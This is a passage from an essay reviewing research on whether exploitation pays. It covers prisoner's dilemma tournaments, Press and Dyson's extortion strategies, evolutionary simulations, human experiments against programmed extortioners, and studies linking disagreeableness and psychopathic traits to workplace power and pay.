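Tit-for-tat did not win a single match, because it never defects more often than its opponent. The program that won the most matches (12, by Rapoport and colleagues' count) averaged 328 points and came eleventh. Across all 15 programs, wins and points were almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that beat more opponents tended to score less. Exploitation did work against some opponents, however. The eleventh-placed program scored 704 points against another entry, more than it could have scored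 by cooperating.

Tit-for-tat won again in Axelrod's second tournament, reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). The 62 entrants could learn from the results of the first tournament. They did not know how long the matches would last, so nobody could plan a betrayal for the final round.

Tit-for-tat's second victory was partly luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs to work on modern computers and ran the tournament 25,000 times, with matches of 63 to 308 rounds. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of mutual retaliation and stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile. The top 15 programs from the original tournament cooperated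 in 80% to 95% of their rounds, while those in the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated in fewer than half.

### Results under other rules

The entrants to the second tournament knew that tit-for-tat had won the first, and many wrote programs that resembled it or worked well with it. Such a field favours reciprocity. Rapoport and colleagues also showed that the format matters by using the original scores to simulate every possible tournament in which the 15 programs of the first contest play in three groups of five and the group winners meet in a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these, and the most successful program won 30%, but the eight nice programs together won 99.7%. Similarly, in Yamamoto (2024), *Axelrod's Round-Robin Contest in a Classroom Setting*, which used beginners' programs, tit-for-tat lost but the nice programs did as well as Axelrod's. The evidence for not defecting first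 is therefore stronger than the evidence for tit-for-tat.

Mistakes are a greater problem for tit-for-tat because one accidental defection can start a long run of retaliation. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, average cooperation in the second tournament fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, slightly less than average, and tit-for-tat finished below Borufsen's program in tenth place.

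Whether exploitation succeeds also depends on the size of the payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that tit-for-tat would lose if a one-sided betrayal earned 200 points and took 200 from the victim, while mutual cooperation earned only 1. A single late betrayal would then wipe out everything the victim had gained from a long partnership. Hobbes's Foole had a payoff of this kind in mind when he spoke of gaining a kingdom, and tournaments with ordinary payoffs provide little evidence about such cases.

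### Press and Dyson's extortion strategies

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described a more sophisticated kind of exploitation. Their extortion strategies depend only on the previous round, yet they guarantee that the player never does worse than the partner in the long run. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point per round. Anything above this is a player's surplus, and an extortioner can force its own surplus to be a fixed multiple of the partner's.

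The table shows a strategy for a multiple of 3. The fourth column gives the extortioner's surplus in a round minus three times the partner's.

| Last round | Extortioner's points | Partner's points | Difference | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 3 | 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 9/13 |
| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | 0 | 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 0 |
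| **Only the partner cooperated** | 5 | 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/13 |
| **Both defected** | 1 | 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

After each round, the extortioner changes its move with a probability equal to the size of that round's difference divided by 13. After cooperating, it switches to defection with probability 4/13 if the partner also cooperated and 13/13 (always) if the partner defected. After defecting, it switches back to cooperation with probability 7/13 if the partner cooperated and 0 if both defected.

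In a long game, the extortioner must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, give or take one. The negative differences therefore cancel the positive ones, and the average difference is zero. This makes the extortioner's average surplus three times the partner's, whatever the partner does.

If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in a proportion c of rounds, where c = (9/13)c + (7/13)(1 − c), which gives c = 7/11. The extortioner gets 3 points in those rounds and 5 in the other 4/11, for an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The partner gets 3 points in the same 7/11 of rounds and nothing in the rest, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11.

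An extortioner's partner can do no better than cooperate, because defecting more often reduces the partner's own surplus in proportion to the extortioner's. If the partner cooperated unconditionally, the extortioner could get 5 points a round by always defecting. Extortion instead exploits partners who learn from experience, because it gives them a reason to keep cooperating.

The strategy earns no surplus against tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player ends a long game with practically the same average as its opponent, so the two surpluses must be equal. Since one must also be three times the other, both must be zero, and each player averages 1 point. Two extortioners who meet also average 1 point, because each surplus would have to be three times the other. Two tit-for-tat players average 3.

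### Extortioners among unconditional cooperators

An extortioner does best in a population of people who cooperate no matter what. Let x be the proportion of extortioners in such a population, and suppose that everyone plays long games with partners they meet at random. An extortioner gets 1 from other extortioners and 41/11 from cooperators, so its average is

x + (41/11)(1 − x) = 41/11 − (30/11)x.

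A cooperator gets 21/11 from extortioners and 3 from other cooperators, for an average of

(21/11)x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − (12/11)x.

The two are equal when 8/11 = (18/11)x, so x is 4/9.

| Proportion of extortioners | Extortioner's average | Cooperator's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.70 | 2.99 |
| 10% | 3.45 | 2.89 |
| 25% | 3.05 | 2.73 |
| 44.4% (four ninths) | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| 60% | 2.09 | 2.35 |

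If players copy whoever earns more, extortion spreads until about 44% of them (4/9) practise it, at which point extortioners earn no more than the others. Everyone then averages about 2.5 points, compared with 3 before extortion appeared. Extortioners already earn less than 3 each once they make up more than about 27% (4/15) of the population.

The mixture is also fragile, because a player who always defects would do better than both cooperators and extortioners. It would get 5 from the cooperators and 1 from the extortioners, an average of 3.2. Defectors would then spread until no cooperators were left.

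### Extortion and generosity in evolving populations

Several researchers have simulated populations in which successful strategies spread and new ones occasionally appear. Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, stress that a spreading strategy increasingly meets copies of itself. Extortioners get only 1 point from each other, so almost any strategy that gets more than 1 point against them can spread among them.

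Adami and Hintze tested a related strategy that holds its opponent's average down to 2 points. They matched it against win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after getting 3 or 5 points and changes it after getting 0 or 1. The controlling strategy won these matches by about 2.45 to 2, but it still died out because win-stay, lose-shift players get 3 points from each other.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) reports that extortion does well only in very small populations, of up to about ten players. In a population of two, an extortioner never plays another extortioner, and lowering the other player's payoff is as good as raising its own. In larger populations, extortioners mostly help other strategies spread. They do as well as unconditional defectors, so they can replace defectors by chance, and once defectors are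 rare, win-stay, lose-shift takes over. Tit-for-tat can play the same role.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the same mathematical family contains generous strategies, which do much better. An extortioner claims the larger share of any gain over mutual defection, whereas a generous player accepts the larger share of any loss compared with mutual cooperation, so it never finishes ahead of its partner.

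One such strategy always cooperates after its partner has cooperated. After its partner defects, it cooperates with a probability of 2/11 if it had cooperated and 4/11 if both had defected. Its score always falls short of 3 points by three times as much as its partner's. When it meets the extortioner described above, the only scores that satisfy both strategies' rules are 2.5 for the extortioner and 1.5 for the generous player. The table gives the left-hand player's average score.

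| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Generous player** | 1.5 | 3 |

The generous player loses every match against an extortioner by one point, but in a large population made up of these two types, generous players earn half a point more than extortioners, whatever the proportions.

In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, populations of 100 that started with extortioners moved towards generosity. When any strategy based on the last round could appear, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance. However, in their model, a generous strategy in a large population can resist every rival only if it loses no more than about twice as much as its partner. The one in the table loses three times as much, so some rivals could exploit it and take over.

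How well generous players do also depends on how many others are generous. Against someone who always defects, this generous player averages about 0.69 and the defector about 2.23. Generous players therefore do better than defectors only if they make up more than two sevenths of the population, so a lone generous player among defectors does worse than they do.

Extortion can last if extortioners recognise each other. Suppose that they cooperate among themselves, like Adeimantus's unjust men in their secret brotherhoods, and extort everyone else. They would then get 3 from each other and 3.73 from unconditional cooperators, who would always earn less and eventually disappear. Adami and Hintze think this advantage would be short-lived, because other players would learn to copy the signal that extortioners use to recognise each other. But programs have used such signals successfully. Glynatsi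 and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, describe how a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs in the 2004 tournament that recognised each other and colluded to raise one member's score. Three of them took the top places. In contests among 164 strategies, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, found that the programs best at resisting invaders used similar recognition signals, called "handshakes".

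Extortioners can also last if they and their partners belong to separate groups, such as buyers and sellers or rulers and subjects, because extortioners then never play one another. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated host animals and the microbes that live in them. When the microbes adapted faster, the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. The slower side wins because it sticks to its strategy while the other side learns to give in. An extortioner that adapts quickly has a reason to defect all the time once its partners cooperate unconditionally, which removes their reason to cooperate.

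All of these models describe what happens after others have copied a successful strategy or learned to resist it, which may take longer than a career. A lone extortioner among people who never retaliate gets 3.73 points a round until they change their behavior, and a swindler who retires before then has no reason to care that swindling will later stop working. The simulations are good evidence against extortion as a general rule, but much weaker evidence against it for one person with a short time horizon and partners who don't retaliate.

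### The winners of later tournaments

Axelrod advised players not to be envious and not to be too clever. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested such advice with 195 strategies in about 45,600 tournaments, varying the opponents, the length of the matches and the rate of accidental moves. No strategy did well under all conditions. In ordinary tournaments without accidental moves, researchers had trained 10 of the top 15 strategies with learning algorithms, using many of the same opponents. This gave those strategies an advantage that a newcomer to a real community would not have.

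The results supported some of Axelrod's advice. Winners nearly always continued to cooperate after mutual cooperation, and they usually cooperated about as often as the average player in their tournament. Contrary to his advice, Glynatsi and colleagues recommend being clever and "a little bit envious". In earlier work, the trained programs cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. Extortion strategies missed the top ranks, probably because they try to exploit every opponent and cannot return to cooperation with one that resists.

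Knight and colleagues put 272 strategies, old and new, into one tournament, in which the best of Axelrod's original entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. They found the same pattern. The best program cooperated in 76% of its rounds, compared with an average of 63%, but the top programs cooperated much less with weak opponents. This is the most favourable tournament evidence for a ruthless agent, since such an agent would willingly cooperate with strong opponents and cheat weak ones. The programs defected selectively, like students with high primary psychopathy scores, but with far better calculation. Their defections could not deter other opponents from cooperating, because no opponent knew how they had treated anyone else.

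Short matches favour plain defection. In some of Glynatsi and Knight's tournaments, matches had a set chance of ending after each round, anywhere from 0% to 100%. The program that always defects typically finished in the top 2% of these tournaments. Against tit-for-tat alone, defecting from the start earns more than cooperating only if the chance of ending is above 50%. But defectors dominated the tournaments at about 10%, presumably because many other opponents were easier to exploit. When the chance was lower, and matches were therefore likely to last longer, defectors no longer filled the top places.

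### People against programmed extortioners

In theory, a person who wants money will learn to cooperate with an extortioner, because cooperating earns them the most. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested this on 60 German biology students. Each student played 60 rounds for real money against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous, without being told that the opponent was a program. The strongly extortionate program and the strongly generous one used the two strategies worked through above.

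The extortioners beat their human partners, as the theory guarantees, but earned less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner averaged 1.92 points per round, about half of the possible 3.73, while the strongly generous program averaged 2.37. The students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortioners and 68% with generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner never cooperated.

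Against the strong extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned about 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by about 2.9 cents. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski interpret withholding cooperation as punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Some may not have worked out that cooperating would earn them more, but students did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were equally complicated and gave similar financial incentives.

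A Chinese experiment had the opposite result. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, had 64 students play 500 rounds against the same two strong strategies and told them they were playing a computer. The extortioner averaged 2.94 points and the generous program 2.26. The students cooperated about equally with both, in 68% of rounds against the extortioner and 65% against the generous program. Those who faced the extortioner averaged 1.70 points, but they cooperated more as the game went on, from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100.

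Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extended the experiment to 256 students to find out which of the two changes had mattered. Extortion earned more only when the experimenters made both changes.

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Students not told about the computer** | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
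| **Students told about the computer** | No clear difference | Extortion earned more |

Playing for longer did not by itself help the extortioner, since students who played 500 rounds without knowing what they faced cooperated less with it as the game went on. People who know that their opponent is a fixed program cannot change its behavior by punishing it and have no unfair intention to resent. A human extortioner would have to convince partners that he was equally impossible to influence. Wang and colleagues suggest that some large institutions may manage this, but it is harder for a coworker or a business partner.

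Even the successful extortioners did not clearly beat cooperation. They averaged 2.94 points, slightly below the 3 that two players each earn by always cooperating, although their average rose to 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. The generous program was also easy to beat, because it forgives many defections and the students defected against it in about a third of the rounds. Neither experiment included tit-for-tat, so the Chinese result shows that extortion can earn more than a very forgiving strategy, but not whether it earns more than a firm one. The students also could not leave the game, as most victims of extortion would want to.

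When people play each other, whether extortion is profitable seems to depend on how power is distributed. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort one another. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes a game in which some players had the power to replace a partner. The 13 of these players who extorted their partners earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 cents for the 16 who did not. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents. The players chose their own behaviour, so part of the difference may reflect who their partners were.

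Rewards for finishing ahead have a similar effect. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human extortioners outscored their partners but earned less from the game itself than generous players. They earned more overall than generous players only when the experimenters added a €10 bonus for beating the partner. A promotion works similarly when two colleagues compete for one post, because the winner needs only to look better than the other.

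## Callous and disagreeable people in the competition for promotion

People competing for a promotion usually know far more about each other than players in a laboratory game do. Colleagues talk, bosses see years of work, and mistreated employees can complain, stop helping or leave. But a manager choosing between candidates often relies on impressions, and a confident liar can make a good one. Psychologists have studied how callous and disagreeable people fare at work by comparing personality with rank, colleagues' ratings and pay.

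### Disagreeable students 14 years later

Having power can make people rude, so a survey of rude directors can't show whether rudeness got them the job. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *People with disagreeable personalities* by using personality questionnaires that people had filled in as students, before they advanced in their careers. They also registered their analysis plans in advance, which left them less room to pick convenient results.

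In the first study, undergraduates and business students at three American universities took a standard personality test for extra course credit between 1999 and 2008. The researchers contacted them again in 2018, an average of 14 years later, and analysed replies from 457 people, aged about 38 on average. The former students answered questions about their influence over decisions and their control over subordinates. They also reported their level in the hierarchy and the total number of levels, and the researchers divided the first by the second to score rank, so someone on the sixth of eight levels would score 0.75. The researchers combined these answers into a single measure of power.

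The second study followed 214 other former students and also asked 540 of their coworkers, two to four per person, to rate the former students' power and behaviour. The former students were fairly honest about their own power. Their ratings of their power within their department correlated at 0.67 with their coworkers' ratings and were no higher on average.

The table shows the difference in power, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in each trait, with the other trait held constant. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

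| | First study (457 people) | Second study (214 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Disagreeableness** | 0.045 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.020 (−0.12 to 0.15) |
| **Extraversion** | 0.252 (0.16 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37) |

These coefficients can be read roughly as correlations. If 100 disagreeable and 100 agreeable people competed for 100 powerful posts, the disagreeable people would get 52 and the agreeable people 48, according to the first study's estimate. In a similar contest between extraverts and introverts, extraverts would get about 62 posts and introverts 38.

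The results rule out a large advantage for disagreeable people but not a small one. The average of the two estimates, weighted towards the more precise one, is about 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. The true split could therefore be anywhere from 56 to 44 in favour of disagreeable people to slightly against them. The studies also give little support to the idea that companies hold selfish people back. As Anderson and colleagues point out, nasty people reached powerful positions about as often as nice ones.

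The researchers also checked whether disagreeableness helped in particular circumstances, but found no clear difference by gender, age, ethnicity, type of degree, size of organisation, time in the job or frequency of changing jobs. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very agreeable or very disagreeable ones.

Disagreeable people may do better in organisations with a harsh and selfish culture, but the difference between cultures was not statistically significant in the first study. Its estimates imply that disagreeableness goes with 0.12 standard deviations more power where the culture is one standard deviation more combative than average, and 0.02 less where it is one standard deviation less combative. The second study's estimate of the difference was less than half as large. Settling the matter would require data on several hundred more people in combative firms.

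### Intimidation and generosity

In the second study, Anderson and colleagues asked what disagreeable people did at work that might affect their power. Participants and their coworkers both rated four kinds of behaviour. The table shows how each kind correlated with power and with the two traits.

| Behaviour at work | Power | Disagreeableness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intimidating others** | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
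| **Building alliances with influential people** | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| **Helping and caring about others** | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| **Doing the job well** | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.28 |

People who did more of any of the four behaviors had more power, and extraverts did more of all four. Disagreeable people were more intimidating but less generous. They were no better than others at building alliances, although popular accounts describe ruthless careerists as especially good at it.

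To estimate how much power disagreeable people gained through intimidation, the researchers multiplied how much more intimidating disagreeable people were by how much more power intimidating people had than equally generous people who intimidated less. The result was a gain of 0.114 standard deviations of power for each standard deviation of disagreeableness. The same calculation for generosity gave a loss of 0.156. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, which would explain why disagreeableness had almost no overall link with power.

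Dividing 0.114 by 0.22, the correlation between disagreeableness and intimidation, gives about 0.5 for the second quantity, more than twice the simple correlation of 0.21 between intimidation and power. The simple correlation is lower because intimidating people tend to be less generous, which offsets part of the power they gain by frightening people. Among equally generous colleagues, the more intimidating ones had considerably more power.

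A ruthless agent who understood this would frighten rivals and be generous to everyone whose support was useful. Byrnes's strategy-stealing argument predicts this, since a callous person can copy a kind person's generosity. On average, the disagreeable people in the study did not behave this way. They may have lacked the patience, failed to see that generosity would help them, or found that colleagues could tell when it was false. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, so they don't show how well a callous person with better self-control would do.

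The analysis of behaviour is also less secure than the overall result, because the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, partly through the same coworkers. People may intimidate others because they already have power, and coworkers may assume that a powerful colleague is good at the job.

Anderson and colleagues' own data give little support to their suggestion that power may have made unpleasant bosses unpleasant. When they measured personality again in 2018, disagreeableness was still unrelated to power. If power had made these people more disagreeable, the two should have been correlated by then.

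### Who took part

In the first study, 506 of the 1,558 people who received the invitation (32.5%) replied. The researchers later excluded 49 of them, mostly because they were students, stay-at-home parents or self-employed. As students, those who replied had had much the same personalities as those who did not, but the sample could still be misleading if disagreeable people with disappointing careers were especially likely to ignore the invitation. The disagreeable people in the sample would then be more successful than disagreeable people in general. The response rate for the second study is unknown, because the researchers wrote to 3,187 addresses, many out of date, and stopped once they had enough replies.

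All the participants had attended selective American universities, so nearly all were capable, and the studies may understate how much competence affects power. The participants' average age was 38, so most were also too young to have reached the top of a large organisation. The results provide little evidence about who becomes chief executive at 55, or about countries where people get promoted in other ways.

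Another limitation is that few participants can have been ruthless. In the first study, the average disagreeableness score was about 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in ten scored above the midpoint, so the study mostly compared agreeable people with slightly less agreeable ones. A charming but callous person might also have described himself as agreeable.

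The studies measured how much power people had gained, and Anderson and colleagues leave open whether disagreeableness helps people keep it. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not directly apply to electoral politics, although he expects disagreeable politicians to have more trouble maintaining the alliances they need.

### Psychopathic managers in seven companies

To study people with more extreme traits, researchers need access to companies, which rarely allow it. Paul Babiak, a consultant to seven American companies, was given access on condition that the data remained confidential. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) studied 203 people whom these companies had chosen for management training. Of these, 158 were already managers, from supervisors to chief executives, and the other 45 were professionals, salespeople and other staff with some leadership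 potential. Babiak scored each of them on the PCL-R after meeting them, observing them at work, and talking to their bosses, colleagues and subordinates.

Four in five people in the corporate sample scored between 0 and 3 out of 40, but eight people, or 3.9%, scored at least 30, the usual cut-off for psychopathy. The researchers converted the scores to those of a shorter version of the checklist to compare them with a sample from the general community. About 3% of the corporate sample reached the equivalent cut-off, compared with 0.2% of the community sample, although the average corporate score was slightly lower.

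The fifteenfold difference depends on eight people. Even in a random sample of 203, eight cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 8%. This sample was not random, since the companies had chosen people they considered promising. One person did all the scoring, so nobody could check whether another rater would have agreed. The study is reasonable evidence that some people with very high scores work in management, but weak evidence about how many do.

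The study by Babiak and colleagues gives no sign that psychopathic traits helped people rise within these companies. The correlation between PCL-R score and rank was 0.02, although the British Psychological Society has cited the study as finding that high scorers tended to hold higher executive positions. Babiak and colleagues emphasise that most of the high scorers held high-ranking positions, but so did most of the sample. Of the nine people who scored 25 or more, seven (78%) were managers of some kind, the same share as among all 203. Four of the nine (44%) were directors or vice-presidents, and none is listed as a chief executive or president, while 56% of the whole sample held the rank of director or above.

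Colleagues and bosses had mixed opinions of the high scorers. Participants had usually chosen the colleagues who rated them anonymously on several skills, and bosses formally appraised their performance. These ratings were available for up to 140 people.

| Rating | Correlation with PCL-R score |
|---|---|
| **Communication skills** | 0.33 |
| **Strategic thinking** | 0.30 |
| **Creativity and innovation** | 0.27 |
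| **Leadership skills** | 0.04 |
| **Boss's performance appraisal** | −0.41 |
| **Management style** | −0.49 |
| **Being a team player** | −0.71 |

People who scored high on psychopathy came across as good speakers with big ideas but were poor managers and even worse colleagues. Their companies still rated them "high potential" as often as they did other employees. Babiak and colleagues conclude that charm and manipulation can make up for poor performance. They suggest that executives mistake grandiosity for confidence, a lack of realistic goals for vision, and a lack of feeling for toughness.

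The correlations are probably too strong, however, because Babiak talked to people's colleagues before scoring them. A complaint that someone took credit for other people's work could raise that person's psychopathy score and also lower their team-player rating. The correlation of −0.71 is therefore partly a result of the same colleagues giving much the same account twice.

Selection could also exaggerate the link between psychopathy and charm. Suppose a company invites people to its training programme if they do excellent work or make an excellent impression. Anyone in the programme who does poor work must then have made an excellent impression. If psychopathic employees tend to do poor work, the ones in the programme will be unusually charming, even if psychopathic employees in general are not.

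A few cases from the study show how hard it is to predict who will lose their job. The companies dismissed two participants for poor performance, neither of whom had scored high on the PCL-R. Two high scorers received warnings and went on probation, one for conflict with his boss and the other for poor technical work. Both then took legal action against their employers, which is an expensive way to keep a job, and both were still employed at the time.

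In *Leaders without ethics in global business*, Boddy, Ladyshewsky and Galvin (2010) surveyed 346 white-collar workers using a psychopathy scale and concluded that ruthless employees are more common at senior levels. A single survey can't show whether such people won more promotions, became more callous after being promoted, or merely looked more callous to others because they had power.

### Becoming a leader and leading well

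Landay, Harms and Crede (2019) combined 92 samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, which gives a more reliable answer than a single study would. They separately examined how psychopathic traits correlated with leadership emergence (becoming a leader), leadership effectiveness (leading well) and transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire people with a shared purpose and pay attention to each person's development. The table shows the correlations.

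| | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Becoming a leader** | Weak positive | Weak positive | Almost none |
| **Effectiveness as a leader** | Weak negative | Weak positive | Negative |
| **Transformational leadership** | Moderate negative | Negative | Negative |

Psychologists usually call a correlation of about 0.10 weak and one of about 0.30 moderate. A correlation of 0.10 is just within the range consistent with the studies of former students, so a "weak positive" link may not conflict with the "no advantage" found in those studies.

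The difference between men and women is harder to interpret. Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, see a double standard: people tolerate or even reward bad behaviour in men but punish it in women. They may well be right, but the effectiveness scores came from ratings by supervisors, colleagues, subordinates and the leaders themselves, according to Iowa State University. We can't tell from ratings alone whether callous women led worse than callous men or only received less credit for leading equally well. Objective results, such as investment returns, would be a better test.

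The evidence from the former students' careers is also inconclusive. About two-thirds of them were women, which could have hidden an advantage for disagreeable men. In the larger study, the estimates suggested a greater benefit for men, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the smaller study, the difference was close to zero.

Landay and Harms also suggest that leaders may do best with a moderate level of psychopathic traits, because very low scorers may be too fearful to make hard decisions. Their meta-analysis found weak curved relationships consistent with this. But Vergauwe, Hofmans and colleagues (2021), in *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness*, found little support for the idea when they compared leaders' self-descriptions with their subordinates' ratings in samples of 178 and 668 pairs. Which psychopathic traits a leader had mattered more.

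The useful trait may be boldness, which some questionnaires count as part of psychopathy. According to *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?*, bold and fearless leaders can benefit their followers and their organisation. Similarly, the meta-analysis *Narcissism and Leadership* reports that narcissists are more likely to become leaders, which their extraversion can explain, but are no more effective in the role. Durham University's *Professor Susanne Braun explores the dark side of leadership* (2026) says that dark traits may advance people's careers by making them appear confident, decisive and ambitious.

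A scrupulous person can also be confident, decisive and ambitious. If people choose leaders for their boldness and sociability, the weak link between psychopathy and leadership overstates the benefit of having no scruples. To isolate that benefit, researchers would have to compare callous and considerate candidates who are equally bold.

### Performance in ordinary jobs

Most employees are not leaders, and their job performance affects whether they become leaders. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, combined 245 samples with 43,907 people. They measured performance by objective results, such as sales, or by other people's ratings, and excluded self-ratings. People who scored higher on psychopathy or Machiavellianism performed slightly worse. People who scored higher on either of these traits or on narcissism did more to harm their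 employer or colleagues, for example through theft, sabotage or bullying. Together, the three traits explained a moderate share of the differences in harmful behaviour but very little of the differences in performance.

O'Boyle and colleagues explain the pattern by the exchange of favours at work. Employees help colleagues who help them in return, and in time they notice who doesn't. Machiavellians are also willing to manipulate people but not necessarily good at it. They consider themselves skilled manipulators, but they read other people's emotions less well than they think. Earlier research suggested that they do relatively well in loosely organised workplaces and less well in those with more rules and structure, presumably because these leave fewer opportunities to exploit.

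O'Boyle and colleagues expected the link between psychopathy and poor performance to be weaker among people in authority. One possible reason is that bosses can use a detached, unsentimental style effectively. Another is that only people who can hide their worst behaviour get into authority. In that case, the link would be weaker because promotion filters out the people whose psychopathic traits are most obviously harmful, not because it makes those traits useful.

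In the newest meta-analysis, *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, Roth and Klehe (2025) combined 166 samples totalling 49,350 people. They found that psychopathy was associated with substantially worse performance, more harmful behaviour and less voluntary help for colleagues, and they contrast these results with the weak effects in O'Boyle's analysis.

Differences between the samples may account for part of the change. Of O'Boyle's 146 samples on performance or harmful behaviour, 60 came from law enforcement and only 11 from management. Those studies most often measured psychopathy with a scale from an old clinical questionnaire, and employees' scores on it varied only about three-quarters as much as those of the group used to standardise it. A narrow range of scores makes any correlation look weaker. Roth and Klehe's studies all appeared between 2008 and 2024, when researchers had questionnaires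 designed for ordinary people.

Roth and Klehe also compared primary and secondary traits. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* that the harm came mostly from secondary traits, such as impulsivity and hostility. Callous and manipulative people also did worse, but by a smaller margin. Much of the poor performance of psychopathic employees therefore seems to reflect a lack of self-control, as it probably did among the prisoners in the card game. Even so, the results do not support the idea that callousness makes people better at their jobs.

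These are all correlations, and the direction of causation is not always obvious. Someone whose boss has treated him unfairly may stop helping colleagues, do less work and describe himself more cynically on a questionnaire. But this probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because psychopathic traits are fairly stable and show up in many other parts of life.

### Why disagreeable people earn more

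The best evidence that disagreeable people get ahead comes from studies of pay. In *Do Nice Guys—and Gals—Really Finish Last?* (2012), Timothy Judge, Beth Livingston and Charlice Hurst reported four studies of agreeableness and income. Agreeable people earned less than disagreeable people, and the gap was larger among men. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for the other main personality traits, including extraversion.

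The Wall Street Journal reported that men who were less agreeable than average earned about 18% more than other men, or $9,772 more a year. Disagreeable women earned only about 5% more than agreeable women, or $1,828 more a year. These figures imply the following approximate incomes.

| | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Men** | $54,000 | $64,000 |
| **Women** | $37,000 | $38,000 |

Agreeable men still earned far more than disagreeable women, so being a man went with a much larger advantage than being disagreeable. The pay gap between disagreeable and agreeable men is bigger at the extremes. The University of Notre Dame describes an analysis of 1,692 people, adjusted for type of job, in which very disagreeable men earned $19,241 more than very agreeable men.

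Judge and his colleagues think that employers expect men to be assertive and penalise those who are not. Their fourth study, an experiment, supported this explanation. If they are right, part of the gap arises because employers penalise agreeable men for defying a stereotype, while disagreeable men benefit from fitting it. Disagreeable men could gain this benefit without lying, betraying anyone or even bargaining harder. A summary of the research attributes the benefit to being "(moderately) disagreeable", which is milder than being ruthless.

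One reason disagreeable people earn more without gaining more power is that pay and power are different things. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a lawyer with a prestigious, well-paid job who has little power within her firm. An employee can win a rise by privately threatening to leave, without colleagues ever knowing. Power over those colleagues depends much more on their cooperation, because they can keep information from a manager they dislike or support someone else for the next post.

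The studies also compared people differently, because income puts everyone on the same scale, whereas the power score depended partly on people's rank within their own organisation. For example, a banker on the third of ten levels who earns $200,000 has a much higher income than the director of a small charity who earns $80,000, but a lower rank. If disagreeable people move to firms that pay well, they could earn more without rising in rank.

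The results may also be closer than they look. Men's incomes vary by much more than the 18% gap between the more and less agreeable halves. If the standard deviation of income was $40,000, for example, that gap of $9,772 would amount to a correlation of about 0.12, just above the upper limit for disagreeableness and power in the studies of former students. Pay might respond slightly more to disagreeableness than power does, and both links could be weak.

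Whether the extra money is worth having depends on what else a person wants. The British Psychological Society reports that in the third of Judge's studies, agreeable people were more satisfied with their lives, had stronger social networks, were more involved in their communities and felt less stress. The researchers called higher earnings for disagreeable men "a victory that may come at some cost".

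People with dark traits are not always satisfied with their careers. In *The Dark Triad traits in the South African workplace* (2025), a survey of 406 working people, those who scored higher on psychopathy or Machiavellianism considered their careers less successful, while narcissism made no significant difference. The survey recruited whoever was easiest to reach and questioned them only once, so it could be that disappointment at work made people more cynical. People with these traits may also do as well as their colleagues but want more.

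## Hedge fund managers and US senators with psychopathic traits

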